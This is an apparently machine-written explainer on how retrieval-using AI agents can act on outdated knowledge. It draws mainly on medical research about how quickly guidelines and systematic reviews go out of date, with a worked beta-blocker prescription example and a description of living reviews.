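# How AI agents should account for out-of-date evidence before they act

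## What does it mean for knowledge to go out of date?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, and use tools such as a search engine, a database, or a form that places an order or changes a record. The model stops learning when its training ends, so developers let the agent fetch text when it needs it, from the web, an organisation's documents or notes the agent stored earlier. This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the fetched text is retrieved knowledge.

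A claim is out of date, or stale, if it was reasonable when it was made but no longer fits the evidence, the rules or the state of the world. For example, a dosing rule or software command that was correct when written can be wrong two years later, even though the text hasn't changed. An agent that acts on retrieved knowledge relies on that knowledge still being correct.

Medicine has studied this problem more than most fields have, partly because it records its knowledge in two standard forms. A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by stated methods. A clinical guideline turns such evidence into recommendations. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Woolf and colleagues, 2012) quotes the definition of guidelines from a 1992 US Institute of Medicine report: "systematically developed statements to assist practitioner and patient decisions".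 One guideline can contain dozens of these statements (the paper's example, on heart failure, has 37), and some can become invalid while the rest stay current.

### How a claim stops applying

The usual advice around 2000 was to print a review date on each guideline. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When should clinical guidelines be updated?*, objected that a fixed date wastes effort in a slow field and comes too late in a fast one. They asked what would have to change for a guideline to need revision, and listed six things:

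1. the evidence on the benefits and harms of existing treatments;
2. the outcomes that people consider important;
3. the treatments available;
4. the evidence that current practice is optimal (if clinicians already do what the guideline asks, it has little left to correct);
5. the values that people place on the outcomes;
6. the resources available for health care.

Only some of these reasons involve new research. Shekelle and colleagues use quality of life to illustrate the second, a change in which outcomes are considered important. Earlier studies and guidelines often left it out, so a recommendation could rest on sound trials and still no longer address what patients wanted to know. There is little evidence on the last two, changes in values and in resources. Shekelle and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody had systematically studied how values change over time, and that health systems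 weigh different factors when they decide what they can afford.

The first item on the list covers two different events. Sometimes a larger or better study corrects an estimate that was wrong all along, and sometimes the facts themselves change. Shekelle and colleagues give an example of the second, carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. Its surgical risk fell substantially over 30 years, which strengthened the case for operating on selected patients. The old risk figures were right for the old surgery and may still be right for a hospital that operates the old way, so an agent needs to know which kind of change occurred, not just that the evidence changed.

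Law and software also have a cleaner kind of change, in which one rule replaces another. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) cites the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which overruled *Chevron* and ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. It also cites programming interfaces that their makers withdraw or replace. In such cases, an identifiable later version or ruling supersedes the old claim, normally on a specific date, whereas medical evidence seldom goes out of date on a particular day.

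When a journal retracts a paper for serious error or misconduct, the findings were usually unreliable from the start, rather than having gone out of date. The difference matters for what an agent does next, because a retraction casts doubt on every past review, note and decision that drew on the paper. By contrast, a doctor who followed the best guideline available in 2015 made no mistake, even if a later guideline reversed the advice.

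A source's age is separate from all of these. Older sources are more likely to need revision, but many of their claims still hold, and some claims in new sources don't. Shekelle and colleagues point out that a guideline may appear in a journal a year or more after its group finished work, and by then new studies may have made it obsolete. A superseded guideline usually contains some recommendations that its successor repeats, so being replaced doesn't make all of its content out of date. A guideline that nobody has replaced can also lag behind the trials.

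### Six dates that get confused

Part of the difficulty is that a single source carries several dates, and it is easy to read one as another.

A review can only cover evidence available by the date of its last literature search. Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues (2026), in *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, searched for studies up to 31 August 2026 and published on 29 September, a quick turnaround of four weeks. Search engines and citations show the publication date, which always makes the evidence look somewhat more recent than it is.

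A rule also takes effect on a particular date, which may be months after it is published, and stops applying on the date it is replaced. The text that the agent retrieves may not include either date.

The last two dates describe what readers did. The retrieval date is when the agent fetched the text. It gives no information about the content, though an agent can easily mistake a page fetched this morning for an up-to-date one. The date of the last check is when somebody last confirmed that the claim still applied. An old recommendation that someone checked recently can be a safer basis for action than a newer one that nobody has checked since it was written.

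A document can be published months after the recommendations it describes. *Australian Clinical Guideline for Diagnosing and Managing Acute Coronary Syndromes 2025* (Brieger, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Australian guideline on heart attacks and closely related conditions. The summary went online on 15 February 2026 and states that the guideline replaces one from 2016. Journalists were already quoting the guideline's recommendations by early September 2025. An agent that sorts by publication date would rank the summary as newer than a large analysis from November 2025, although the recommendations came before that analysis.

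The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's guideline body, dates each recommendation separately, which helps readers who know what the labels mean. In the heart failure guideline, NICE's *Update information* explains that "[2003, amended 2018]" means that reviewers examined the evidence in 2003 and that a 2018 wording change altered the recommendation's meaning. A program that uses the later year would date the evidence fifteen years too late. NICE's heart attack guideline has recommendations marked "[2020]" next to others marked "[2007, amended 2020]". Its update information also records a December 2024 change that only added links.

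Some standards are meant to prevent this. *Guide to clinical practice guidelines* describes the Institute of Medicine's standards, under which a guideline should state when it was published, when its evidence was reviewed and the proposed date of the next review. The Guidelines International Network asks for an expiry date, a description of the updating process, or both.

### A worked example: renewing a beta-blocker

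Suppose a clinic uses an agent to handle repeat prescriptions. It receives a request for metoprolol, a beta-blocker that slows the heart and reduces its need for oxygen. The patient had a heart attack two years ago and received a stent. The heart's main chamber now pumps out 57% of its blood with each beat. This share is called the ejection fraction, and 50% or more counts as preserved. The patient has normal blood pressure and no angina or rhythm disorder. The agent searches the clinic's documents, finds an older guideline that recommends lifelong beta-blockers for every heart attack survivor who can tolerate them, and renews the prescription for another year.

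That recommendation had good grounds. Cosentino and colleagues describe an early trial in which 7.2% of patients on propranolol died, against 9.8% on placebo, and a meta-analysis from the late 1990s that found 23% lower mortality. According to CNIC, the Spanish cardiovascular research centre, lifelong treatment was standard for more than 40 years, regardless of heart function. But the trials behind it came from the 1970s and 1980s, before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries and prescribed statins. About 70% of heart attack patients now have preserved heart function.

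The first large modern test in those patients was REDUCE-AMI, reported in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction and Preserved Ejection Fraction* (Yndigegn, Lindahl and colleagues, 2024). The trial randomly assigned 5,020 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50% to a beta-blocker or none. After a median of 3.5 years, 7.9% of the beta-blocker group and 8.3% of the other group had died or had another heart attack. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups, was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.16), where 1 means no difference. Only about 4% of each group died, so the drug could prevent far fewer deaths than in the old trials. The low death rate also makes a small benefit hard to detect.

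Two more trials with conflicting results were reported on the same day in August 2025. REBOOT, which assigned 8,505 patients in Spain and Italy with an ejection fraction above 40%, found no benefit from beta-blockers. The hazard ratio for death, another heart attack or admission for heart failure was 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22), according to a release from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2025). *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction in Patients without Heart Failure* (Munkhaugen, Kristensen and Halvorsen, 2025) reported the combined BETAMI-DANBLOCK trial of 5,574 patients in Denmark and Norway with an ejection fraction of at least 40%. In that trial, 14.2% of the beta-blocker group had an event, compared with 16.3% of the others, and the hazard ratio was 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98).

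Some of the disagreement comes from what each trial counted. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* compares REBOOT's three-item endpoint with BETAMI-DANBLOCK's six-item endpoint, which added strokes, unplanned procedures to reopen arteries and dangerous rhythms. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because the benefit in BETAMI-DANBLOCK was mostly fewer new heart attacks (5.0% with beta-blockers against 6.7% without), which both trials counted. Deaths were nearly equal. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* suggests that the results also differed because BETAMI-DANBLOCK had more patients with mildly reduced heart function and fewer taking the other modern heart medicines.

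Pooling patients from several trials and splitting them by ejection fraction clarified much of the evidence. Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues (2025), in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction*, combined 17,801 patients at 50% or above and found no evident benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07). A companion analysis of 1,885 patients at 40–49% found a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97). The second group is small, and Cosentino and colleagues caution that the trials happened to use the 40–49% band, which is not based on an established biological threshold.

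These trials don't quite answer the agent's question, because they tested *starting* the drug and the agent is deciding whether to *continue* it. ABYSS, a 2024 trial, enrolled 3,698 patients a median of 2.9 years after their heart attack and had half of them stop. It failed to show that any added risk from stopping was within a fixed margin. The hazard ratio for stopping was 1.16 (1.01 to 1.33), on an endpoint that included hospital admissions for cardiovascular reasons. In SMART-DECISION, reported in *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026), stopping after at least a year met the trial's margin, with a hazard ratio of 0.80 (0.57 to 1.13). An analysis that pools both trials gives a hazard ratio of 1.09 (0.97 to 1.24). Cosentino and colleagues observe that the upper end is very close to the margin of 1.25. Renewal was the cautious choice for this patient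 on the evidence of autumn 2024. Two years later, stopping is a reasonable option, though not required.

Guidelines differ in how far they reflect these results. Cosentino and colleagues summarise the European and American guidelines. *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* (Chapman, 2025) gives the Australian wording, and Primary Care Notebook's *NICE guidance* gives NICE's.

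| Guideline | Advice where heart function is not reduced |
|---|---|
| European (ESC), 2023 | Routine beta-blocker above 40%, as a weaker recommendation than at 40% or below |
| American (ACC/AHA), 2025 | Start within 24 hours whatever the ejection fraction; separate American guidance on chronic disease says to reassess after a year |
| Australian, 2025 | Consider withholding after a procedure to restore blood flow, if other treatment is optimal |
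| English (NICE) | Consider continuing for 12 months, then discuss stopping or continuing |

The American and Australian guidelines both came out after REDUCE-AMI but gave different advice. In *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, Jernberg (2026) criticizes the American panel for acknowledging the trial but leaving its recommendations unchanged. Jernberg was one of the REDUCE-AMI investigators, yet asks only for an end to routine long-term beta-blockers in patients who have an ejection fraction of 50% or above and no other reason to take them. Jernberg says patients below 50% should stay on the drug, and that those with angina, fast heart rhythms or hard-to-control high blood pressure may also benefit.

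For the middle group, the old advice has gained support. The American College of Cardiology's *ESC Releases New Guidelines For Cardiac Rehab, CKD and HF* (2026) reports that the ESC's new heart failure guideline counts any ejection fraction below 50% as reduced and recommends beta-blockers for these patients even before symptoms of heart failure appear.

The sentence that the agent retrieved, "beta-blockers for every survivor", is out of date for a patient with an ejection fraction of 57%. The action it recommends is still right for a patient at 45% and was never in doubt for one at 35%, so replacing it with "stop beta-blockers after a heart attack" would harm patients who should still take them. Renewing the prescription was defensible, but the agent was wrong to treat the renewal as routine, because the patient was due a conversation about whether to continue.

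### Why retrieval can bring the old text back

Retrieval is meant to prevent this sort of error by giving a model text more recent than its training, but it can also return outdated text. A typical search component scores passages by how closely they match the query in wording or meaning, not by whether they still apply. For a question about beta-blockers after a heart attack, an old guideline scores about as well as its replacement. Old versions also stay in document stores, and copies remain on other websites.

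Retrieving an outdated document can be worse than retrieving nothing. A model trained on the trials from 2024 and 2025 might give a sound answer unaided, then abandon it when given an older guideline. Ahmed and colleagues call this stale-document poisoning, and found it in every model and subject area they compared. It can happen without forgery or tampering, because the document is genuine and was once correct.

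One useful way to state the problem is to give each document *d* a validity period *I*, the span of time during which its recommendation holds. An agent acting at time *t* may rely on *d* only if *t* falls within *I*. The beta-blocker case needs a separate *I* for each group of patients, and arguably for each country. A publication date gives at best a rough idea of when *I* begins. When it ends depends on a later trial, ruling or software release that could not have been known about when the document was written.

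## How quickly do clinical reviews and guidelines go out of date?

Nobody can tell from a single guideline when it will go out of date, but researchers can measure how long a large group of guidelines or reviews stayed valid. They use survival analysis, a method borrowed from studies of how long patients live after a diagnosis, to estimate the share of documents still valid one, two or five years after a starting date.

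### How a survival study of documents works

To measure how long a document stays valid, researchers first decide what marks the end of that period, which statisticians call the event. It might be a new trial that contradicts the document, an expert panel's judgement that the text needs revision, or the publication of a replacement. Researchers also choose a start date, usually the date of publication or of the last literature search.

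Some documents are still valid when the study ends. If a guideline was published a year before then and is still valid, the researchers know only that it lasted at least a year. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Researchers would underestimate how long documents last if they dropped the censored ones, and overestimate it if they assumed those documents stayed valid forever.

The Kaplan-Meier method avoids both errors by using each document for as long as the researchers could observe it. At each time *t*ᵢ when events occur, it divides the number of events, *d*ᵢ, by the number of documents still valid and under observation just before, *n*ᵢ. The estimated share still valid at time *t* is the product of the steps up to then:

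*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ), over all *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*

In a hypothetical study of ten guidelines, one goes out of date in the first year, which leaves 90% valid. The study ends before two of the other nine, which are recent, reach their second year, so seven remain under observation. One of those seven goes out of date in the second year. The estimated share still valid after two years is therefore 0.9 × 6/7, or 77%. Excluding the two recent guidelines would give 75%, and counting them as valid for both years would give 80%.

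These estimates form a survival curve when plotted over time. The median survival is the time at which the curve falls to 50%. The method assumes that censored documents would have gone out of date at the same rate as the rest, which may be wrong if, for example, the newest documents cover the fastest-moving topics.

### Systematic reviews

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005. Each review pooled the results of controlled trials of a particular drug, device or procedure. The researchers looked for the first update signal, meaning new evidence large or different enough to warrant revising the review. They found one for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time to a signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6).

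Many reviews went out of date much sooner than the median. A signal appeared within two years of publication for 23% of reviews, within one year for 15%, and by the day of publication for 7%. Cardiovascular reviews reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of the others, though the confidence interval is wide (1.36 to 5.34). Reviews whose original trials had disagreed with one another also went out of date faster (hazard ratio 2.15).

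These numbers depend on what the team counted as a signal, which a supplement, *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007), defines. To look for numerical signals, the team added the new trials to the original pooled results for deaths and the review's main outcomes. It counted a signal if a result gained or lost statistical significance, or if the size of the effect changed by at least half. For example, a treatment that had appeared to cut the risk of death by 30% might appear to cut it by only 10% once the new trials were added. The team ignored trivial crossings of the significance threshold, such as a p-value that moved from 0.041 to 0.059.

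The team also looked for signals by comparing conclusions. It placed each review on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" to "definitely ineffective", with "uncertain" in the middle, and did the same for later large trials, pooled analyses, guidelines and textbooks. A difference of two or more points was a "potentially invalidating" change, which meant clinicians should no longer act on the review. Serious new harms and clearly better alternatives also counted as potentially invalidating. A difference of one point was a "major" change, as was evidence that a treatment fails in some groups of patients. The beta-blocker trials would probably count as major because they undercut the old advice for only some patients.

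### Why a signal doesn't mean the old advice was harmful

Some signals support the original review's advice, so a doctor who had followed it would have been right. For example, the team recorded a signal if later trials moved a treatment from "probably effective" to "definitely effective", or showed that it also worked in children.

Only 8 of the 100 reviews had a potentially invalidating signal. *Examples of Systematic Reviews with Qualitative or Quantitative Signals for Updating* (2007) describes each of them, and the consequences of following the old review vary a good deal:

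- A 2001 review found more deaths among critically ill patients who received albumin, a blood protein used as a replacement fluid. Three years later, a trial of 6,933 patients found no difference in deaths between albumin and salt water. Doctors who had avoided albumin because of the review had done their patients no apparent harm.
- A 1996 review reported that calcium supplements in pregnancy cut the odds of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, by 62%. A trial of healthy women in their first pregnancy found no significant benefit the next year. For women like these, following the review mostly meant taking a supplement that didn't help.
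- A 2001 review recommended a drug combination for hepatitis C. A year later, a newer version cleared the virus in 56% of patients, compared with 44% on the old one. The old treatment still worked, but less well.
- A 1995 review found that steroids didn't reduce deaths from septic shock. In 2002 a trial found that low doses did reduce deaths in patients whose adrenal glands were responding poorly. A doctor who relied on the older review would have withheld a treatment that might have saved some of them.

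When an agent finds a signal that a review or guideline may be out of date, it should usually read the new evidence before acting. Reversing the old advice every time would lead to new mistakes.

Studies that count changed conclusions get much lower figures than studies that count signals. Most of the data come from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews and intends them to be updated. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) traced 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010, of which 293 had been updated by June 2017. Of these updates, 204 pooled results for a main outcome, 77 of the 204 added trials, and 8 changed a conclusion. *The epidemiology of systematic review updates* (Bastian, Doust and colleagues, 2019) examined an older group of 177 Cochrane reviews updated in 2003 and found that the update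 made a major change to the conclusions of 2.8%.

These low percentages are reassuring about the typical review, but they cover only reviews that somebody updated. Bashir and colleagues also found that the median time to update was 48 months for the eight reviews whose conclusions changed and 33 months for the others. With only eight such reviews, the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the hope that authors make the most important updates first.

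### Whole guidelines

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues, 2001) gave the first estimate of how long guidelines stay valid. It covered 17 guidelines issued in the 1990s by the US government agency now called the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The researchers surveyed the 170 members of the original panels, 71% of whom replied, and searched for new evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about the last. From a survival curve, they estimated that 90% of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years (2.6 to 4.6) and half after 5.8 years (5.0 to 6.6). They advised checking guidelines every three years.

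According to AHRQ's own summary, *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), this assessment gave a guideline the verdict "withdraw" if even one key recommendation was in doubt or one new one was needed. The guidelines on heart failure and unstable angina received this verdict. The cardiac rehabilitation guideline did not, even though it belongs to the same fast-moving specialty, so a specialty's average can be misleading about a particular topic.

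English guidelines lasted about as long. Alderson, Alderson and Tan (2014) estimated that NICE's clinical guidelines had a median life of 60 months (confidence interval 51 to 69). About 86% were still up to date after three years.

Both guideline curves fall slowly at first and then steeply. In the NICE group, 14% of guidelines went out of date in the first three years and about another 36% in the next two. New evidence may really make guidelines go out of date faster from around that age. But NICE was then assessing its guidelines three years after publication, so part of the steep drop may come from when it checked them. NICE might not have noticed until the third year that a guideline had gone out of date in its second.

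### Single recommendations

An agent usually acts on one recommendation, so it matters how long each one stays valid. Researchers in Spain studied 113 randomly sampled recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke prevention and childhood obesity. They repeated the original literature searches and screened 39,136 references. They counted a recommendation as out of date once a study that could prompt a change to it was published. One year after the original search, 92% of recommendations were still valid, falling to 85.7% after two years, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The researchers couldn't calculate the median time until a recommendation went out of date, because fewer than half had done so.

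Such figures depend heavily on judgement. In the Spanish project, clinicians and a methods specialist agreed poorly on which new studies were important enough to count. Of the 113 recommendations, 25 needed attention, but new evidence reversed the direction of only one, on drug treatment for depression.

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared successive editions of 11 American heart guidelines. They looked at the strongest class of recommendation, which tells doctors that they should give a treatment or perform a procedure. Of 619 such recommendations in the earlier editions, the later editions kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and left out 10.8%. The share kept ranged from 15.4% to 94.1% across the guidelines.

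Recommendations with better evidence were more likely to be kept. Panels kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on a single trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on expert opinion. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that the odds of a downgrade, reversal or omission were about three times as high for the two weaker kinds of evidence as for several randomised trials.

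These figures compare one edition with the next instead of covering a fixed number of years, so they are not quite survival figures. An omitted recommendation may also still be sound, since the panel might have thought it too obvious to print or moved it to another guideline. Nor does keeping a recommendation prove that it is still valid. The American panel left its beta-blocker advice unchanged after REDUCE-AMI, and that advice would have counted as kept.

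### NICE's COVID-19 guidelines

The largest study of individual recommendations, *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 NICE guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. NICE ran these as living guidelines, with weekly searches and revisions whenever something important changed. The recommendations lasted a median of 739 days, about two years. Those about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments such as breathing support. Once a trigger for change appeared, NICE took 29 days on average to publish the update or withdraw the recommendation.

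The 739 days do not measure how long COVID-19 evidence stayed valid. Of the 1,182 recommendations, 1,074 rested on the committee's consensus, a label that McFarlane and colleagues used when no references supported the recommendation. More than half concerned the organisation of services, and new trials were seldom the reason these changed.

The study also defined an event broadly. Of the 954 updates and withdrawals it counted, 163 were minor changes, such as a new link or a clearer phrase. It classed the other 791 as "major", but these included withdrawals, mergers with another guideline, and new evidence reviews that left the wording unchanged. Many of the reported survival times fall between 733 and 795 days, which suggests that NICE withdrew or merged large blocks of recommendations at about the same time. If so, the median reflects the end of the emergency as much as new research.

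The drug figure is a better guide to how fast evidence moved, although it still includes withdrawals and minor edits. Among recommendations about treatments, those based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 205 days, compared with 354 for those based on consensus. In American cardiology, by contrast, recommendations backed by trials lasted longest. The most likely explanation is that the two fields were at different stages. Several completed trials can settle a question in cardiology, whereas in 2020 and 2021 one trial of a COVID-19 drug often meant that more were on the way. Strong evidence is therefore a good sign that a recommendation will last, but mainly where research on the question has slowed down.

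### Why the figures differ

| Documents | What counted as going out of date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 systematic reviews (Shojania and colleagues) | First new evidence that warranted an update | Half after 5.5 years |
| 17 US guidelines (Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues) | New evidence and expert judgement called for an update | 10% after 3.6 years, half after 5.8 |
| NICE guidelines (Alderson and colleagues) | Guideline no longer up to date | 14% after 3 years, half after 5 |
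| 113 Spanish recommendations | First new study that could prompt a change | 8% after 1 year, 22% after 4 |
| 1,182 NICE COVID-19 recommendations (McFarlane and colleagues) | Any update or withdrawal, including minor edits | Half after 2 years |

The studies behind the first three medians measured different things, so it is partly a coincidence that the medians are all close to five years. Their agreement is weak support for using five years as a rule of thumb.

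Estimates of how quickly guidelines go out of date depend heavily on whether they count whole guidelines or single recommendations. Suppose a guideline has 40 recommendations. At the Spanish rate, seven or eight would be out of date after three years, yet a panel could reasonably call the guideline as a whole up to date. So even when a guideline is current, the one recommendation an agent retrieved from it may not be.

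How long a document appears to stay current also depends on how closely people check it. NICE's staff searched every week during the pandemic, so they found changes within days that an ordinary guideline group would have found years later, if at all. If nobody checks a document, no changes are recorded and it appears never to go out of date. The short survival times in the COVID-19 study come from both a fast-moving disease and close checking, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

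Most newer data cover how often authors update their reviews. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, tracked 8,477 Cochrane reviews and found that 64.3% had never been updated. Among the rest, the median interval between versions was 57.2 months. This is close to the five-year medians in the table, but it measures how quickly authors update reviews, not how quickly reviews go out of date. It also leaves out every review still awaiting its first update, an error the Kaplan-Meier method is designed to prevent. Li and colleagues note that some of those reviews may not need an update because no important new study has appeared.

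The best direct measurements of lost validity are fairly old. The 100 reviews came out between 1995 and 2005, and the Spanish guidelines in 2008 and 2009. Research output has grown since then, which might shorten the time that reviews and guidelines stay valid. But in well-studied fields, each new trial is a smaller part of the total evidence, so it may be less likely to change the conclusions. These figures are too old to show which effect is larger.

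### How old the search is on the day of publication

Most of these studies measure from publication, which comes some time after the last literature search. Shojania and colleagues measured from both dates. They found that 15% of reviews had a signal within one year of publication and 23% within two, compared with only 4% and 11% within one and two years of the end of the search. The figures differ because new trials kept appearing while the reviews were in analysis, writing and peer review.

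That delay is long, and it varies widely:

| Documents | Median time from last search to publication |
|---|---|
| Reviews of COVID-19, 2020–21 | 3 months |
| Cochrane's living reviews of COVID-19 | 5 months |
| Reviews in medical journals, 2009–11 | 8 months |
| Reviews of treatments for other diseases, 2020 | 8 months |
| Campbell reviews | 20 months |
| German clinical guidelines | 25 months |
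| Patient versions of German guidelines | 36 months |

The figure for 2009–11 is from *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* (Beller, Chen and colleagues, 2013), which examined 300 reviews and found delays of up to almost four years. A decade later, the usual delay had hardly changed. *Are COVID-19 systematic reviews up to date and can we tell?* (McDonald, Turner and colleagues, 2023) found a median of 253 days from search to publication for reviews on subjects other than COVID-19, and 29% of those reviews took at least a year. The COVID-19 reviews took 91 days, so authors and journals can work much faster when they have to. About a third of the non-COVID-19 reviews gave no search date in the abstract, so an agent that retrieves only the abstract won't see one.

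Even a few months' delay can leave a review out of date. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, measured the five-month delay shown in the table. They also checked 16 of the reviews against a full list of trials. The reviews didn't mention 49 relevant trials, with more than 14,000 participants, that had come out between a review's submission and its publication.

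Delays were longer at the Campbell Collaboration, which produces reviews on social policy. *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* reports a median delay of 20 months and suggests slow peer review as one possible cause.

Guidelines add another stage, because a panel has to agree on what the evidence means for practice. Hellbrecht, Könsgen and colleagues (2025), in *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*, studied 49 German guidelines with plain-language versions for patients. The median time from literature search to publication was 25 months for the guidelines and 36 months for the patient versions. If the guidelines' recommendations went out of date at the Spanish rate, which is measured from the search, about one in seven would already have had new evidence against it as written when the guideline was published. An agent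 that retrieved a patient version on the day it was published would typically be relying on a literature search about three years old.

The delay looks similar when measured from the publication of a new trial. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* traced 22 new treatments that entered German cancer guidelines between 2022 and 2024. Recommendations based on phase III trials, the large comparisons that usually come before a drug's approval, appeared an average of 1.7 years after the trial was published. Those based on smaller, earlier trials took an average of three years.

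Official standards allow some of this delay. Cochrane requires a search within 12 months before publication and prefers one within six. Under AMSTAR 2, a widely used checklist for judging the quality of reviews, the search can be up to 24 months old when the review is completed. In *Publication lag in interventional, RCT-based meta-analyses within top-tier general medical journals*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) plan to measure how well Cochrane and four leading medical journals met these limits between 2023 and 2025. One reason they give is that the existing data on the delay are largely outdated.

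## How do living reviews and guidelines keep up with new evidence?

Much of the delay between search and publication comes from how review teams organise their work. They search once, spend months on analysis and peer review, publish, and may not return to the question for years. Teams that maintain a living review keep searching after they publish and revise the review when new evidence warrants it. Otherwise, they use the same methods as for an ordinary systematic review.

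Cochrane first planned to update all its reviews whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and finally according to need and priority (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016, *When and how to update systematic reviews*). Living reviews concentrate the updating effort on a small number of questions.

### Choosing the questions

Cochrane (2019) set three conditions in its guidance for living reviews, and a review should meet all of them before it starts:

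1. The question is a priority for people who make health decisions.
2. The existing evidence leaves important uncertainty.
3. New research is likely to appear and to affect the conclusions.

Authors can judge the second condition using GRADE, a widely used system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Cochrane reasons that new studies seldom change a conclusion rated "high". That rule is sensible, but questions that seem settled can reopen. Garner and colleagues describe a well-known Cochrane review which found that steroids given during preterm labour benefit the baby. The question seemed closed until a large 2015 trial in low- and middle-income countries found that promoting the treatment increased newborn deaths.

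The team also has to be able to keep updating the review. Cochrane asks whether it has a project manager, a search specialist and at least two people who can screen new studies every month.

### Searching every month

A living review starts from a complete review with an up-to-date search. The team then searches the main databases and trial registries every month, and other sources, such as regulators' websites, every three or six months. Software that recognises reports of randomised trials can cut the number of records to read by about 30%.

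Each monthly search has one of three results:

- **Nothing new.** The conclusions stand, and an editor adds a note with the date of the latest search.
- **New studies that probably won't affect the findings.** The authors set them aside for a later version, if the editors agree. The note gives the number of studies waiting.
- **New studies that probably will affect the findings.** The authors begin a full update, and the note tells readers that one is coming. The monthly searches continue in the meantime.

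Cochrane puts these notes in a "What's New" table, so readers can see how recent the search is without waiting for a new version. An ordinary review looks the same in all three cases until its next edition comes out. When many new studies are appearing, Cochrane also lets authors publish updates on a fixed schedule. The most frequently updated of its five pilot reviews came out every four months.

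Some teams combine scheduled searches with triggers, which are events that prompt an extra check. For example, *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, a plan for a living review, schedules a search every six months and allows an unscheduled update after a major regulatory approval or an important trial. Triggers let a team respond quickly to prominent events, and scheduled searches pick up studies that attracted less attention.

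### Deciding whether new evidence matters

The hardest step is to judge whether new studies would change a conclusion. Authors can add the new data and rerun the analysis, or try to predict the result. Cochrane notes that nobody has established how large a change warrants a new version. Researchers at the University of Ottawa and at RAND, an American research organisation, each developed a method for making this judgement without a full update.

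The Ottawa method uses the signals that Shojania and colleagues applied to their 100 reviews, such as serious new harm, a clearly better treatment or a change of at least 50% in the size of the effect. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) lists nine criteria, seven qualitative and two quantitative. Some depend on the strength of the source. For example, findings opposite to the original ones are potentially invalidating if they come from a strong source, but count as only a major change if they come from a weaker one, such as a smaller trial.

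Potentially invalidating evidence has to come from a "pivotal" trial, or from a review or guideline that includes at least one new trial. A trial counts as pivotal if it appeared in one of five leading general medical journals or was at least three times as large as the biggest trial in the original review. This rule is quick to apply but crude, because a small trial in *The Lancet* qualifies but a trial in a specialist journal doesn't, even if it is twice the size of any earlier trial.

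The numerical thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews* tried five methods on 80 Cochrane reviews. Only three flagged any reviews as potentially out of date. The strictest method flagged none, because no review had gained enough new studies to pass its test. Lowering one method's threshold from a 50% change in effect to 25% brought the total flagged to 12.

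The RAND method relies more on expert opinion. Researchers list every conclusion in the review and ask experts, including some who didn't work on the review, whether each one still holds. They also search only five general medical journals and about five specialist ones. They then give each conclusion one of four grades, from "still valid" to "out of date".

In 2009 the RAND team graded the conclusions of 11 AHRQ reviews. The US agency then paid for full updates of nine of them, including two that the team had rated a low priority, which let researchers check the grades for missed changes as well as false alarms. Shekelle, Motala and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews*, matched 127 of the 149 original conclusions to conclusions in the updates.

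| Grade in 2009 | Basis for the grade | Good match with update | Fair match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | No new evidence or only supporting evidence, and every expert who replied agreed | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| Possibly out of date | Some evidence that might change the conclusion, or a minority of experts thought so | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| Probably out of date | Substantial evidence that might change it, or a majority of experts thought so | 7 | 0 | 0 |
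| Out of date | Evidence that the conclusion no longer applied, such as the withdrawal of a drug | 4 | 4 | 0 |

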